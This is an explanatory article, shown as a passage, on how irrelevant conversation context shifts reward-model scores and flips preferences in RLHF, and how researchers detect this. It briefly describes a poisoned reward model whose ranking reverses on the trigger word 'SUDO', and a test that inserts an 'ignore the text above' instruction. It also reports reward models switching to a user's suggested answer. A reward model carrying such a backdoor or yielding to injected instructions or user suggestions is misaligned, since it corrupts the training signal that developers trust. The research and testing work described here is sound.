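# How reward models respond to irrelevant conversation context, and what this does to preference judgements

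## What does a reward model read, and how is it checked against people?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a language model's response, given the conversation before it. Developers build reward models because they cannot write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers is better. Developers collect many such comparisons, train the reward model to predict them, and then use its scores to train the language model, called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

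The score depends on the context as well as the response. Context is everything in the reward model's input before the response: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the chatbot), the earlier turns and the latest user message. Much of it is essential, since nobody can grade an answer without the question. But some of it can change the score even though it has no bearing on which answer people would prefer.

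### From conversation to number

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example conversation in which the system prompt tells a chatbot to answer in the style of a pirate. The user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the assistant answers six, and the user asks whether it is sure. Suppose the policy then produces two candidate replies. Reply A takes the claim back, and reply B sticks to six.

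A language model takes in a flat sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so a short script called the chat template first converts the conversation into one. The script goes through the messages in order and puts a marker before each one, labelling it "system", "user" or "assistant", and another marker after it. The policy receives a sequence that ends with an open assistant turn for it to fill, while the reward model receives one in which the candidate reply already fills that turn. The sequences for replies A and B are therefore identical until the replies begin. Only the markers separate the reply being scored from the pirate instruction and the earlier mistake about six helicopters.

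The sequence then passes through a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, which computes a hidden state (a long list of numbers) at every token. A causal mask limits each position to information from itself and the tokens before it, as Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, explains. The last token is thus the only one whose hidden state can draw on the whole conversation and the whole reply. A small output layer turns that one hidden state into the score. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on reward models for cultural propriety, gives the usual formula:

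r(x, y) = w · h_last + b

Here x is the context, y the response, h_last the hidden state at the last real token, w a list of learned weights and b a learned constant. The result can be any number, positive or negative.

*CRISP* retrains the entire network along with the new layer, while *OR Else* (2026) freezes a small Llama model and trains only an output module of about a million parameters. *CRISP* caps the input at 2,048 tokens and *OR Else* at 512, so reward models of this sort may not read all of a long conversation.

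Ordinary training ignores a reward model's output at every position except the final token. Nikulkov, who works at Meta, tested seven standard reward models. At the final token, their scores ranked the better response higher in 84 to 94% of pairs. Halfway through each response, the figure was 48 to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. A model that Nikulkov trained to produce meaningful scores throughout reached 88.9% at the halfway point, so the first half did contain usable information. In a standard reward model, an earlier turn, relevant or not, can affect the score only through the hidden state at the final token.

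### Training on comparisons

People supply comparisons and the network outputs scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives:

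P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. If people preferred A, the training loss for that pair is:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

If the reward model scores reply A at 1.4 and reply B at 0.2, the margin is 1.2 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 0.77. The loss is about 0.26 if the annotator picked A and about 1.46 if the annotator picked B, in which case training would raise B's score relative to A's. With equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693.

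Adding ten to both scores leaves the margin, the probability and the loss unchanged. As *OR Else* points out, training on comparisons doesn't determine the zero point of the scale, so a score of 1.4 is meaningful only relative to another score. Likewise, a change in context that moves both replies' scores equally (a common shift) leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas one that moves them by different amounts (a differential shift) changes the margin.

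### Models that compare, and models that judge

The design above scores each response separately, without the other response as input. In the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) calls this pointwise scoring and describes it as the most widely used pattern. "Reward model" without a qualifier means this pointwise, scalar kind.

Some reward models take both responses as input together. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) gave their model a single text containing the prompt and both responses, and it returned one number. They then swapped the order of the responses, ran the model again and took the difference between the two numbers. They say this matches human choices better than scoring each response separately. A response no longer has its own score, although leaving the second response empty gives a rough substitute. *You Only Judge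 Once* (2026) extends the idea to any number of candidates in one pass, which saves computation. In models like these, the competing responses are also context that can affect the result.

A third option is to prompt a general language model to act as a judge, with no special output layer. The model receives the question, the two answers and written instructions, and writes a verdict. One well-known prompt asks for a short explanation followed by a letter for the winner or for a tie. It also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, which suggests that its designers expected these to bias the verdict.

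Neither approach is better on every kind of question. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares both on one leaderboard. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters came top overall with 84.1%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 79.5%. On the mathematics questions, Gemini scored 89.8% and the scalar model 77.6%.

### Where the labels come from

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same context, one of which a person has labelled better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the most widely used collections of these pairs, HH-RLHF, built at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and received two possible responses at each turn. In the helpfulness half of the data, they chose the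 better response. In the harmfulness half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* response. The company mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues note that, as a result of this set-up, conversations improve over time in the helpfulness half and deteriorate in the harmfulness half, so the earlier turns differ systematically between the two.

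Annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale, but most teams reduce the answer to "A" or "B" before training. The preferred response only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong. In multi-turn data, people usually judge only the last response. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for instance, three to five independent annotators saw conversations of up to 2,000 words and judged only the final assistant turn.

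Other datasets collect their labels differently:

- SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, employs no annotators. It pairs comments on Reddit posts that ask for advice and infers the preference from upvotes.
- *HelpSteer* (2023) has 10,459 single-turn prompts with four responses each, which about 200 annotators in the United States rated on five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity.
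- *HelpSteer2* (2024) has 10,681 prompts with two responses each and drew on about 1,000 annotators, up to five per response.

The standard check on a reward model is its agreement with human preference labels, also called pairwise accuracy. This is the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the human-preferred response higher. Random scores would give 50%. Agreement depends only on which response scores higher, so a margin of 0.01 counts the same as a margin of 5.

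### Why the labels are noisy

Agreement of 100% is neither attainable nor desirable on most human data, because people disagree with one another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, culture, expertise, the wording of instructions and the design of the interface among the things that change a label. Carelessness explains only some of the disagreement. A manual review of disputed examples in *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found people who wanted different lengths, formatting or kinds of refusal, and creative requests where the choice came down to taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels carry no signal at all, because the annotator had no preference before being asked for one. Hiring more annotators would not fix those labels, although it does average out lapses of attention.

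*HelpSteer2* measured the noise in its human ratings with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. The first round of helpfulness ratings reached only 0.465. Removing annotators who were unreliable or often disagreed with the others raised it to 0.706, and the final dataset reached 0.791. Its successor *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which asked annotators to compare responses directly, reached 0.878 by keeping the three most similar annotations per task, then dropping widely split cases and those with no overall preference. Discarding annotations that disagree raises kappa by construction, so the later figures describe agreement in the cleaned data better than agreement among people.

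In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic error detector over several datasets, and it flagged 3.58% of the samples in HelpSteer, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP. Nobody relabelled the flagged samples, and the SHP figure is doubtful. If nearly half of the labels were random errors, no model could match much more than half of them, yet most of the reward models that Kumar and colleagues trained on SHP's legal advice section agreed with at least about 79% of its labels. The ordering of the datasets is probably more reliable than the percentages.

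*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling for accuracy on older human test sets at 60 to 70% for this reason. One model in the paper's results exceeded that ceiling, averaging 77.2% across four earlier test sets. Still, a reward model that agrees with 70% of such labels may be doing about as well as the labels allow.

Benchmark designers have mostly responded by choosing questions with a defensible answer. RewardBench consists of prompts with one chosen and one rejected response, where the choice rests on something checkable, such as a bug in code or a wrong fact. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most of them the reward model must pick the right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. These labels are cleaner, but they largely record correctness, which is narrower than what people prefer. Long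 conversations are also rarely tested. Of everything Lambert and colleagues assembled, only one older set, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, has more than one turn.

### What the scores are for

Developers use the scores in three main ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to one prompt and the system returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. In data filtering, developers score a large pool of responses and fine-tune a model only on the highest-scoring ones.

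Benchmark accuracy predicts how well a reward model will select among sampled answers better than it predicts how well the model will work in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 sampling and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the selected answers. In reinforcement learning, with 17 reward models, the benchmark identified the poor ones but did little to distinguish the rest. Models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, and some high scorers did badly because they came from a different model family than the policy.

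Best-of-n sampling compares only responses to the same prompt. Data filtering can do the same by keeping the best response to each prompt, or it can keep the highest scores in the whole pool. In a toy example in Lambert's textbook, with five prompts and four responses each, the second method keeps two responses to one prompt and none to another. That method compares scores across prompts, which the training loss never did, so the arbitrary zero point can affect which responses it keeps. If an irrelevant sentence raised the scores of all responses to one prompt by the same amount, the best response to that prompt would stay the same, but the sentence could still determine whether the prompt was included in the training data.

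## When is context irrelevant, and when can it change a preference?

The natural standard for whether context is irrelevant is the judgement of the people whose preferences the reward model has to predict. A change of context, such as an added sentence, a missing turn or a different system prompt, is irrelevant to a preference pair if those people would still prefer the same response.

Whether a change to the context is irrelevant therefore depends on the replies being compared as well as on the change itself. If a user who mentions that she is a doctor asks for the capital of Australia, and one reply says Canberra and the other Sydney, her remark has no bearing on which is better. But if she asks about a drug, and the replies differ in how much pharmacology they assume she knows, her remark may determine which is better. So nobody can list the irrelevant phrases in advance.

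In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgement is basic if it is meant to apply in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. They argue that many preference labels, perhaps most, are non-basic. For example, the better reply to a technical question may depend on the user's education, and the better reply to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives. Annotators who don't know these things have to guess, which may help explain why two annotators agree on only about 65% of pairs.

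### The formal definition

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to detect and correct the problem, gives a formal definition. Let h(x, y) be the reward that people would give response y in context x if anyone could measure it, and let A be the response they prefer to B. Now change the context to x′, and perhaps also the wording of the responses to A′ and B′, keeping their substance. The change qualifies as "semantic-preserving" if the human order holds before and after it:

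h(x, A) > h(x, B) and h(x′, A′) > h(x′, B′)

The reward model r has a preference instability on this example if at least one such change reverses its order:

r(x, A) > r(x, B) but r(x′, A′) < r(x′, B′)

Two of the three kinds of change in the paper alter only the responses. The third alters only the context, by adding a trigger word that reverses the reward model's ranking because someone has poisoned its training data. For example, when the question is which state produces the most peaches, the model prefers "California" to "Georgia", but adding the word "SUDO" after the question reverses that preference. Studying context alone means keeping the responses fixed, so A′ = A and B′ = B.

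Under this definition, a pair is vulnerable if even one irrelevant change to the context reverses the ranking from right to wrong. The definition doesn't measure how often ordinary conversation would cause a reversal. It also excludes cases where an irrelevant sentence corrects a wrong ranking, even though the ranking still depends on something it shouldn't.

Human preferences are the hardest part to check, because h is not observable. Common sense is enough for a nonsense word after a question about peaches, but a remark about the user's age or mood requires asking people. The definition concerns only the order of the responses, so it allows legitimate changes in the margin. For example, a context that turns a mild human preference into a strong one should widen the margin. A preference flip is therefore better evidence of an error than a change in the margin alone.

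### Common and differential shifts

The arbitrary zero point of the scores can differ from one context to the next, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, set out. Let c(x) be any function of the context alone, and define a second reward model r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then:

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Every margin is the same under r and r′, so training on pairs never determines c(x). This result predates *Poolwise*; *PITA* (2025) attributes it to a 2023 lemma by Rafailov and colleagues. The result doesn't hold for reward models that learn from absolute ratings, because their loss penalises any gap between the score and the rating.

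In practice, the level of the scores is partly predictable from the prompt. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of five language models and averaged the scores. They then tried to predict that average using only an embedding (a list of numbers representing the prompt's content). For one reward model, a linear predictor explained 46 to 59% of the variation on new prompts, depending on the language model. Some of that variation must reflect real differences in how well the language models answer, so the result is not a measurement of c(x). But it suggests that reward models learn some shared scale that the loss does not require. Hasanaliyev and colleagues only speculate about why.

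To see when a shift in scores matters, suppose people prefer reply A, which the reward model scores 2.0, to reply B, which it scores 1.4. Now suppose we add an unrelated earlier turn, perhaps about the user's weekend.

| Effect of the unrelated turn | Score of A | Score of B | Margin | Predicted probability that people prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Lowers both by 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
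| Lowers A by 1.0 and B by 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Lowers A by 1.0 and B by 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.45 |

When both scores fall by 1.0, the ranking and the loss stay the same. When A falls by 1.0 and B by only 0.2, the ranking reverses, which is called a preference flip, and the loss on the pair rises from 0.44 to 0.80. Reply A scores 1.0 in each of the last three rows, so its score alone doesn't show whether the ranking changed.

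A preference flips when the new context lowers the preferred reply's score more than the other's, and the difference is larger than the original margin. Here the difference is 0.8 and the margin was 0.6. A pair with a margin of 3 would have kept its order under the same change, so how much agreement falls depends on how many close pairs a dataset contains.

Real reward models can change their preference in response to a user's guess, even though the guess has no effect on which answer is correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, adding a line in which the user writes "I think the answer is" followed by a suggestion. Among the questions where a model had ranked the correct answer first, it switched to the user's suggestion 11.7% to 86.9% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

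### Two opposite errors

Spurious sensitivity occurs when irrelevant context changes a reward model's score or ranking. Context neglect is the opposite failure, where a change in context reverses people's preference but the model's ranking stays the same.

A reward model that ranked two responses without regard to the conversation around them would avoid spurious sensitivity, but it would also miss real changes in preference. Suppose people prefer response A in one context and response B in another. A model that ranks the responses the same way in both contexts gets exactly one of the two right. On a dataset made entirely of such examples, its agreement with people is 50%, the same as guessing, however capable it is otherwise. It would still get a perfect score on a test that measures only stability.

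### When the context should decide

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset on this principle, called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). One prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Completion A covers nutrition and the history of the dish, and completion B covers sales and supply chains. The context is either a short criterion ("considers the economic impact...") or a scenario, such as a high school student preparing for a business competition. Each criterion or scenario has a counterpart that reverses the preference. The data was generated with GPT-4 Turbo. When people checked 100 samples from each version, they agreed with the labels on 97% of the criterion samples and 95% of the scenario samples.

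They also tried two blunter instructions on ordinary preference data. In one, they described the task as a game of nonsense and told the model to rate at random, which should lower agreement with the human labels to 50%. In the other, they asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor responses higher, which should push agreement well below 50%. The table shows the percent agreement for four of the models. The last three columns use conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers.

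| Model | RPR, no context | RPR, criterion | RPR, scenario | Arena, no added context | Arena, "rate at random" | Arena, "rate poor responses higher" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 77.6 | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 72.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 |
| Mistral RM after training on RPR | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 77.2 | 53.5 | 51.8 |

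UltraRM, an ordinary scalar reward model, clearly uses context in RPR, yet an instruction to prefer bad responses lowers its agreement only from 77.1% to 71.9%. One plausible reason for the difference is that an RPR criterion mentions something visible in one of the completions, so the model can often choose correctly by matching words. Scenarios require more inference, and accuracy on them is about ten points lower. The instruction to prefer bad responses contradicts nearly everything the model learned about quality, and no normal user would write it, so failing to follow it is less worrying than failing on the scenarios. The retrained model's near-perfect RPR scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote both its training examples and the test.

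Pitis and colleagues split the error in a margin into two parts. Write Δ for the true margin of a pair and Δ̂ for the model's. If the true context is c and the model in effect assumes ĉ, then:

|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term on the right is the error that would remain if the model had the right context. The second is the error added by assuming the wrong one. This added error can be large because a reward model without information about the user still makes default assumptions, which may suit one user and contradict another's preferences. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo relabel the RPR test set on behalf of five invented users. Without a user profile, their retrained model agreed with 78.0% of one user's labels and 31.3% of another's. With the profiles, agreement rose to 91.8% and 81.5%.

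A reward model can also reach high agreement while ignoring context. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models pick the response that suits a particular user 70 to 75% of the time without seeing anything about that user, because what individuals want overlaps with what most people want, such as a clear structure. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a stricter test, which reverses the preferences in a user's earlier choices, keeps both candidate responses the same and checks whether the model's choice reverses too. It counts only cases where the dataset's own rules imply that the choice should reverse.

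Most real context contains both relevant and irrelevant information. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 165,888 preference pairs. It combines value profiles from respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with style preferences, such as warm or cold and verbose or concise. Each of the resulting 288 user profiles contains about 200 statements of values and four of style. For a question about the importance of family, for example, most of the 200 value statements are irrelevant.

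With the full profile, the best of six models chose the right response less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant facts, accuracy exceeded 99%. The second figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly from the relevant facts, but it does show that the pairs are solvable. The 25-point gap could arise because a model missed the one statement that mattered or because the other 199 swayed it, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these errors.

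The models also gave some relevant facts more weight than others. When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, with no instruction about which to prioritise, all six models favoured style, by 33 percentage points on average. The imbalance persisted when Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four statements about values and four about style, so the length of the values section does not explain it.

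Filtering context by topic would not be enough to separate irrelevant context from context that can change a preference. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that remember their users' preferences, keeps the preference and the request fixed and changes only the situation. For example, a stored liking for spicy food is relevant to a request for a dinner recipe, but it shouldn't guide the answer if the dinner is for a toddler. A classifier that was not given the situation recommended applying the preference in 99.4% of pairs, although the pairs include situations where applying it is a mistake.

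### Expertise, mood and motive

Some facts about a user are hard to classify, including their expertise. A novice and an expert who ask what a database schema is probably want different answers, but two papers differ on what those answers should be. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Siyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that gave novices longer, step-by-step explanations and experts short ones full of jargon. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) also reserves the jargon for experts, but recommends short answers for novices, who are easily overwhelmed. Given "I'm new to this", a reward model could thus find support for favouring either the longer reply or the shorter one. In Siyan and colleagues' timed exams, the non-experts did not always benefit from the fuller answers, even if they would prefer them with more time. This suggests that the effect of one piece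 of context, such as expertise, can depend on another, such as time pressure, but it is a hint at most because they analysed only 13 participants.

A credential can also be evidence that an answer is correct. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that language models adopt a suggested answer more often when its source is said to be more accurate. An annotator who doesn't know the answer might reasonably do the same. "I'm a chemist and I think it's B" is then relevant only to annotators who can't check the answer.

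In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) argue that a response should receive the same score whatever the user's state of mind. They had three reward models score one response to each of 127 questions under descriptions of different users. When the user was described as distressed, ArmoRM raised its scores by 0.76 standard deviations relative to no description, while Skywork lowered them by 1.12. Harry and colleagues argue that the two models can't both be right.

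Neither claim follows from the data. With only one response per question, there is no margin to measure, and the whole change in scores could be a shift common to all responses. Skywork's scores also fell by 1.02 for a "driven" user, nearly as much as for a distressed one, so most of the drop may come from including any user description. Identical scores would also be a bad goal. Harry and colleagues describe a good professor who reassures an anxious student before explaining the content and answers a confident one directly. If each response scored the same for both students, the margin between the reassuring reply and the direct one would also be the same, and training on those scores would not reward a policy for adapting to the student.

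The user's motive shows a problem with the definition itself. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people harmless-looking requests and a motive to adopt. For example, a request for classic jokes came either from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wanted to offend people. The participants rated responses ranging from flat refusal to full compliance. Motive had a negligible effect on their ratings overall, and they liked full compliance best whether the motive was benign or malicious. But most of the reward models tested shifted their preference from full or partial compliance to refusal when the motive was malicious.

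Under a definition based on human preference, that reversal is spurious sensitivity. Yet few developers would want to remove it, and Zheng and colleagues call this sensitivity to context valuable. Participants in their study played the person asking, so the study measured that person's preference, and somebody who wants offensive jokes is pleased to get them. Zheng and colleagues could not verify that people stayed in role. A bystander may judge differently. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked bystanders whether a request is safe to answer in a given context. According to AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* summary, the benchmark has 450 queries, each with one context intended as safe and one as unsafe, and about 21 annotators judged each combination. So anyone who claims that some context is irrelevant has to specify who is judging: the user, an outside annotator or the developer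 whose rules the model should follow.

Even users' own preferences may be a poor guide to which context is relevant. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people clearly prefer AI that validates them unconditionally. If that preference decides what is relevant, a user's stated opinion is relevant context, and a reward model that favours agreement is working correctly. The bias in training labels seems milder. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found the preferred responses somewhat more validating on average. There were many ties, and the largest differences were often in cases where the user deserved agreement. Still, when a question has a checkable answer, correctness is a safer test than an annotator vote for deciding whether the user's opinion should matter.

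## How can spurious sensitivity be detected?

The basic test is to change the context, keep both responses the same, and compare the scores before and after. Researchers have tried several kinds of change, but none rules out every explanation for the results.

### Adding unrelated text

The simplest test is to add unrelated text to the conversation while keeping the question and both responses the same. A correct reward model should rank the responses in the same order with or without the added text.

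*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) reports a thorough version of this test, on language models answering questions rather than on reward models. The extra text came before the question and was one of four kinds: made-up words built from random letters, random tokens, random web pages, or earlier turns in which the model answers other questions. Made-up words are the cleanest choice because they contain almost no information, but hardly any users write like that. Web pages and earlier turns are more realistic, but some may be relevant by chance.

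In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested reward models with a more hostile insertion. They put the better response before the prompt, followed by an instruction to ignore the text above. The reward model should still score that response higher. But the inserted text repeats only the better response, so a reversal might only mean that the model penalises replies that copy from the prompt, which is a real weakness but a different one from being distracted by small talk.

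If an insertion changes the ranking, the cause could be the text's topic, length or position, or the presence of another turn. Separating these causes requires the further insertions described under the controls below.

### Removing earlier turns

History ablation removes context instead of adding it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 163 multi-turn conversations and scored each final response, unchanged, under two shortened histories, one with only the last user message and one without the earlier assistant turns. If the removed turns were irrelevant, a correct model should rank responses as before.

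But earlier turns often matter. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether a computer-use agent has completed its task, based on screenshots and the agent's written thoughts and actions. Deleting the text reversed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. Since each verdict is either right or wrong, these figures imply that about 15% of verdicts went from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. The fall in accuracy suggests that the text helped the judges, so the reversals can't all be counted as spurious.

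Deleting turns also shortens the input and can leave an odd conversation, such as three user messages in a row. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a study of language models in long conversations, deals with this by replaying finished conversations. It keeps the user's messages, changes the assistant's earlier ones and includes a length-matched control. It then repeats the procedure on one assistant turn at a time to find which one made the difference. The same approach would work for a reward model, with the final response fixed.

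### Scoring a response under another prompt

Prompt substitution replaces the whole prompt and keeps the response the same. Here a correct model's score *should* change, because an answer about tax law is a bad reply to a question about soup. A stable score would indicate context neglect.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used several kinds of replacement:

- four random prompts from the same dataset
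- the four most similar prompts, by shared words or by embedding
- four random prompts within 10% of the original's length
- three related prompts that ask for something else
- one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond."

Random prompts are the easiest case, since a model could reject the mismatch based on topic alone. Related prompts are harder because the topic matches and only the task differs. The length-matched prompts control for prompt length, which could otherwise explain a fall in score.

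Even so, a single response can't show whether the score fell because of the mismatch. Moving response A from x to x′ also changes its score by c(x′) − c(x), the difference between the two prompts' arbitrary offsets. Moving a second response B between the same two prompts and subtracting removes that term:

[r(x′, A) − r(x, A)] − [r(x′, B) − r(x, B)]

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses the same cancellation in a training method. The method scores each response under its own prompt and under a version of that prompt with different demographic wording. The reward gap is the difference between the two scores.

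### Rewording the prompt

A paraphrase changes the wording of the prompt and is supposed to keep its meaning. If the meaning stays the same, a correct reward model should rank the responses in the same order, and there is little reason for their scores to change.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reworded only the prompt, so any change in score comes from the context. Wu and colleagues reworded the prompt and both responses together. This is a harder test, but a reversed preference could come from any of the three texts.

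The rewriter may change more than it should. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a second model check their 1,407 paraphrases, and it judged that 90% preserved the task. Dropping the rest changed the average shift by at most 0.016 standard deviations, so bad paraphrases don't explain their results. They also found no valid paraphrase for 50 of their 519 prompts. Those prompts were longer than the others (a median of 113 words against 40), and half had several turns, so the test covers long conversations less well.

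A rewriter can also make changes it wasn't asked for. *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring how an attribute of a response affects its reward, illustrates this with texts that contain typos. The rewriter is asked to change only one attribute but fixes the typos too, so comparing the original with the rewrite mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of better spelling. *RATE* therefore has the rewriter restore the original attribute in a second rewrite, and compares the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling, so the attribute is the main remaining difference. The same method could be applied to conversation context, for example by removing a user's age from a prompt and then having the same rewriter put it back.

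### Changing the template markers

The last design keeps the wording of all messages the same and changes only the markers that the chat template puts around them. No reader's preference would depend on these markers, so a correct reward model should keep its ranking.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed markers and measured how far scores still fell under random wrong prompts. Removing the start marker changed that fall by at most 0.12 standard deviations. Removing the end marker reduced it by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five main models that have one, probably because the score is then taken at the end of the reply itself, where the model was never trained to give one. So the test can't separate sensitivity to the marker from the effect of taking the score at an unfamiliar position. It is most useful as a warning that a formatting mistake can invalidate all the other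 tests.

### What each measure registers

Some measures register common shifts as well as differential ones, and others only differential shifts.

| Measure | Definition | Common shift | Differential shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score shift | Change in one response's score, divided by the standard deviation of the original scores | Yes | Yes |
| Margin change | Change in the difference between two responses' scores | No | Yes |
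| Flip rate | Share of pairs whose order reverses | No | Only if it outweighs the original margin |
| Rank correlation within a prompt | Similarity of the order of several responses before and after | No | Only if the order changes |
| Rank correlation across prompts | The same, with all responses in one list | Yes, if it varies between prompts | Only if the order changes |
| Between-prompt share | Share of score variance that lies between prompts | Yes, if it varies between prompts | Yes |

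Score shift is the easiest measure to misread. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) defines an ideal debiased model as one whose score stays the same when only a spurious factor changes. By that standard, a model fails if an edit shifts both responses' scores by the same amount, even though this reverses no preference. Wu and colleagues use ranking instead, because few edits are perfectly neutral. For instance, putting quotation marks around both responses might justify a slightly lower score for each, but it gives no reason to change which one is preferred.

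The standard deviation covers scores from all prompts, but scores for responses to the same prompt usually vary less. If 64% of the variance lies between prompts, the typical spread within a prompt is only 0.6 of the overall standard deviation. A shift that looks small in this unit can therefore be larger than many of the score margins between responses to the same prompt.

The between-prompt share is the variance in scores between prompts divided by the total variance. If the variance is 1 between prompts and 1 within them, the share is 0.5. Adding an unrelated offset to each prompt's scores, with a variance of 2 across prompts, raises the share to (1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75 without changing how the responses to any prompt are ranked. A high share doesn't necessarily indicate an error, because some prompts attract better responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore compare it with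 the share in human ratings, which was about zero on HelpSteer2 and 0.26 on HelpSteer.

Average accuracy is a poor substitute for the flip rate. When Zhang and colleagues put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the average accuracy of the language model gpt-4.1 stayed the same to one decimal place. Yet its accuracy on individual questions changed by 4.3 percentage points on average, and fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth. Gains on other questions cancelled the losses. A reward model's agreement with human labels could hide reversals in the same way.

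### DynaCF's formulas

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, combine margin change and flips in one number, which they use to give less weight to unreliable examples during training. They take a preference pair in which people chose A over B, and make several versions of A with different formatting, verbosity or tone but the same content. For version k, written A′ₖ:

m = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

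m′ₖ = r(x, A′ₖ) − r(x, B)

Δₖ = |m − m′ₖ|

Fₖ = 1 if m′ₖ < 0, and 0 otherwise

The sensitivity score is the average of Δₖ plus μ times the average of Fₖ, where μ sets how heavily a flip counts.

*DynaCF* changes only the chosen response. Since B's score is the same in both margins, it cancels, and Δₖ is simply the change in A's score. To measure sensitivity to context, replace the second line with:

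m′ₖ = r(x′ₖ, A) − r(x′ₖ, B)

Now both scores can move, and the same formula for Δₖ measures only the differential shift.

Three details need changing for an audit. Fₖ equals 1 whenever the new margin is negative, even if the model had already ranked the pair wrongly, so a flip rate should count only pairs where the margin changes sign. Raw margins aren't comparable between reward models with different scales, so Δₖ should be divided by a standard deviation. *DynaCF* also gives a pair a sensitivity of zero when it has no valid edits, which is harmless in training but would make an audit record untested pairs as stable.

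### Controls

**Length.** Any insertion makes the input longer, so a test needs a second insertion with the same length but different content. If made-up words cause as many flips as a realistic conversation, the conversation's content probably isn't the cause. The test also needs more than one length. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of gpt-5.4, the effects of 10 and 100 made-up tokens on individual questions had a correlation of 0.59, but the correlation between 10 and 10,000 tokens was only 0.08. Long insertions affected largely different questions rather than just amplifying the effects of short ones.

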